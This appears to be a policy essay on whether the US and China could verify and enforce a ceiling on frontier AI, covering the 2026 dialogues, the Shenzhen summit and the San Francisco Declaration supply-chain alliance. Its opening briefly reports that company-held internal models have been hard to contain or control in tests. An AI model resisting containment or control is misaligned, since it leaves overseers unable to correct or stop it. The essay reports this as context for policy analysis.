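Rival governments can test a company's models only if the company sells them. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That might protect the public from misuse, but it would also hide the most advanced models from everyone outside the companies.

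A government also has to know what its own companies have built before it can promise another government that they are complying. If an American company secretly passed the ceiling, Washington could be breaking the agreement without knowing it. Beijing would have little reason to believe that Washington hadn't known, and would probably respond as it would to a deliberate breach.

Existing rules give the two governments only a partial view. A 2025 California law requires large developers to send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their AI models, but these summaries are not independent measurements of capability. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public.

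The US government has shown that it can control what American companies sell abroad. On 16 November, according to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The government has set no comparable limit on the AI models American companies may train at home. Such a limit would be harder to impose than export controls, which deprive chip companies of some foreign customers, because it would stop the leading AI companies from building their main product.

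Beijing can probably make its companies obey more easily than Washington can, because courts and elections constrain it less. It would still depend on the companies for information, and local governments might protect a successful one, much as state encouragement helped Chinese vitamin producers expand. The more power Beijing has over its companies, the less believable it would be if it blamed one of them for a violation.

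### From Beijing to Washington

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). If Coe and Vaynman are right about arms control, that argument would make Beijing more reluctant to disclose much.

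US and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where the two countries agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The American side calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had adopted the term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers only to AI.

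Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

A channel of this kind could let each government explain actions that looked like cheating, as refiners did at the Sugar Institute's weekly meetings, but only if it covered suspicious conduct as well as accidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear after the summit what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would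 staff it or what would happen after an alert.

American officials also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

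### The meeting in Shenzhen

The next exchange was due in November. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said the two sides expected to share ways to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command. The plan did not commit either side to slowing development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders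 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent confirmed it.

Even on Bessent's account, the military pledge would not restrain frontier AI. Either country could build a system far past any proposed ceiling and still keep the pledge by having an officer approve what the system recommended. The pledge would also be hard to check, because an outsider could rarely tell whether the officer had made a real decision.

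Neither government seems to have announced a result from the November round of dialogue by early December. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### An alliance of suppliers

While these talks went on, the United States was organising other countries to protect AI technology from risks involving China. On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026) takes this list of ten governments from the State Department. Early reports, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relied on the Financial Times and counted nine.

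The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. It covers software, materials, know-how, manufacturing equipment, ports, energy systems and communications. The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. The declaration contains no shared list of controlled technologies and no binding joint export controls on China, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, although some EU members feared that the American rules were too broad.

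China's foreign ministry objected, saying that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed groups around it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain.

A US–China agreement would need an alliance much like this one. Japan and South Korea, two of the suppliers it would depend on, have already signed, and the Netherlands may follow. Taiwan was not among the first ten signatories. If the United States and China agreed on a pause, the alliance's working groups could in principle track sales to third countries.

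Redirecting the alliance would be awkward, because its members joined to secure their own place in the AI economy. If the club were limited to the United States and China, the United States would have to tell Japan, India, Britain and the Gulf states that it was now working with the rival they had agreed to guard against to exclude them.

China has also used supply chains as a weapon. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, Wu notes, and the declaration is partly an attempt to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals. As each country relies less on the other's supplies, both lose some of their power to punish cheating without racing or sabotage.

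### Willingness to restrain

So far the two governments have agreed to measures that require them to give up little. A government would accept an incident channel whether it wanted a pause or planned to race and only wanted to avoid an accidental war. The channel therefore does little to reduce the suspicion, central to Fudenberg and Koh's model, that the rival will never stop.

American statements are more informative because they oppose restraint. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view might still accept a ceiling that preserved the lead, but Beijing would have good reason to refuse it. China's calls for human control are weaker evidence that it is willing to stop. China is behind, so it would benefit if safety concerns slowed the United States, and Xi's published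 remarks proposed no limit on China's own systems.

The trade truce is a more encouraging precedent. Each government has held back measures against the other, and in September they extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, so the relationship can survive some provocation. But tariffs are public, and a government can reverse them in a day. Each side can therefore monitor the other almost perfectly, and neither can gain a decisive advantage by breaking the truce. According to Friedman's theory, cooperation should be easiest under these conditions.

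It also depends on two people, Trump and Xi. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump promised Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, the year Plan A's agreement would begin.

None of this shows how either government would behave under a real ceiling, because neither has had to give up a system it wanted or open a data centre to the other's inspectors. Attitudes could also change quickly, as the superpowers' views on arming their allies did in the 1960s. A modest commitment that each side could catch the other breaking, such as giving notice of every new data centre above 100 megawatts, would be better evidence than further statements about human control.
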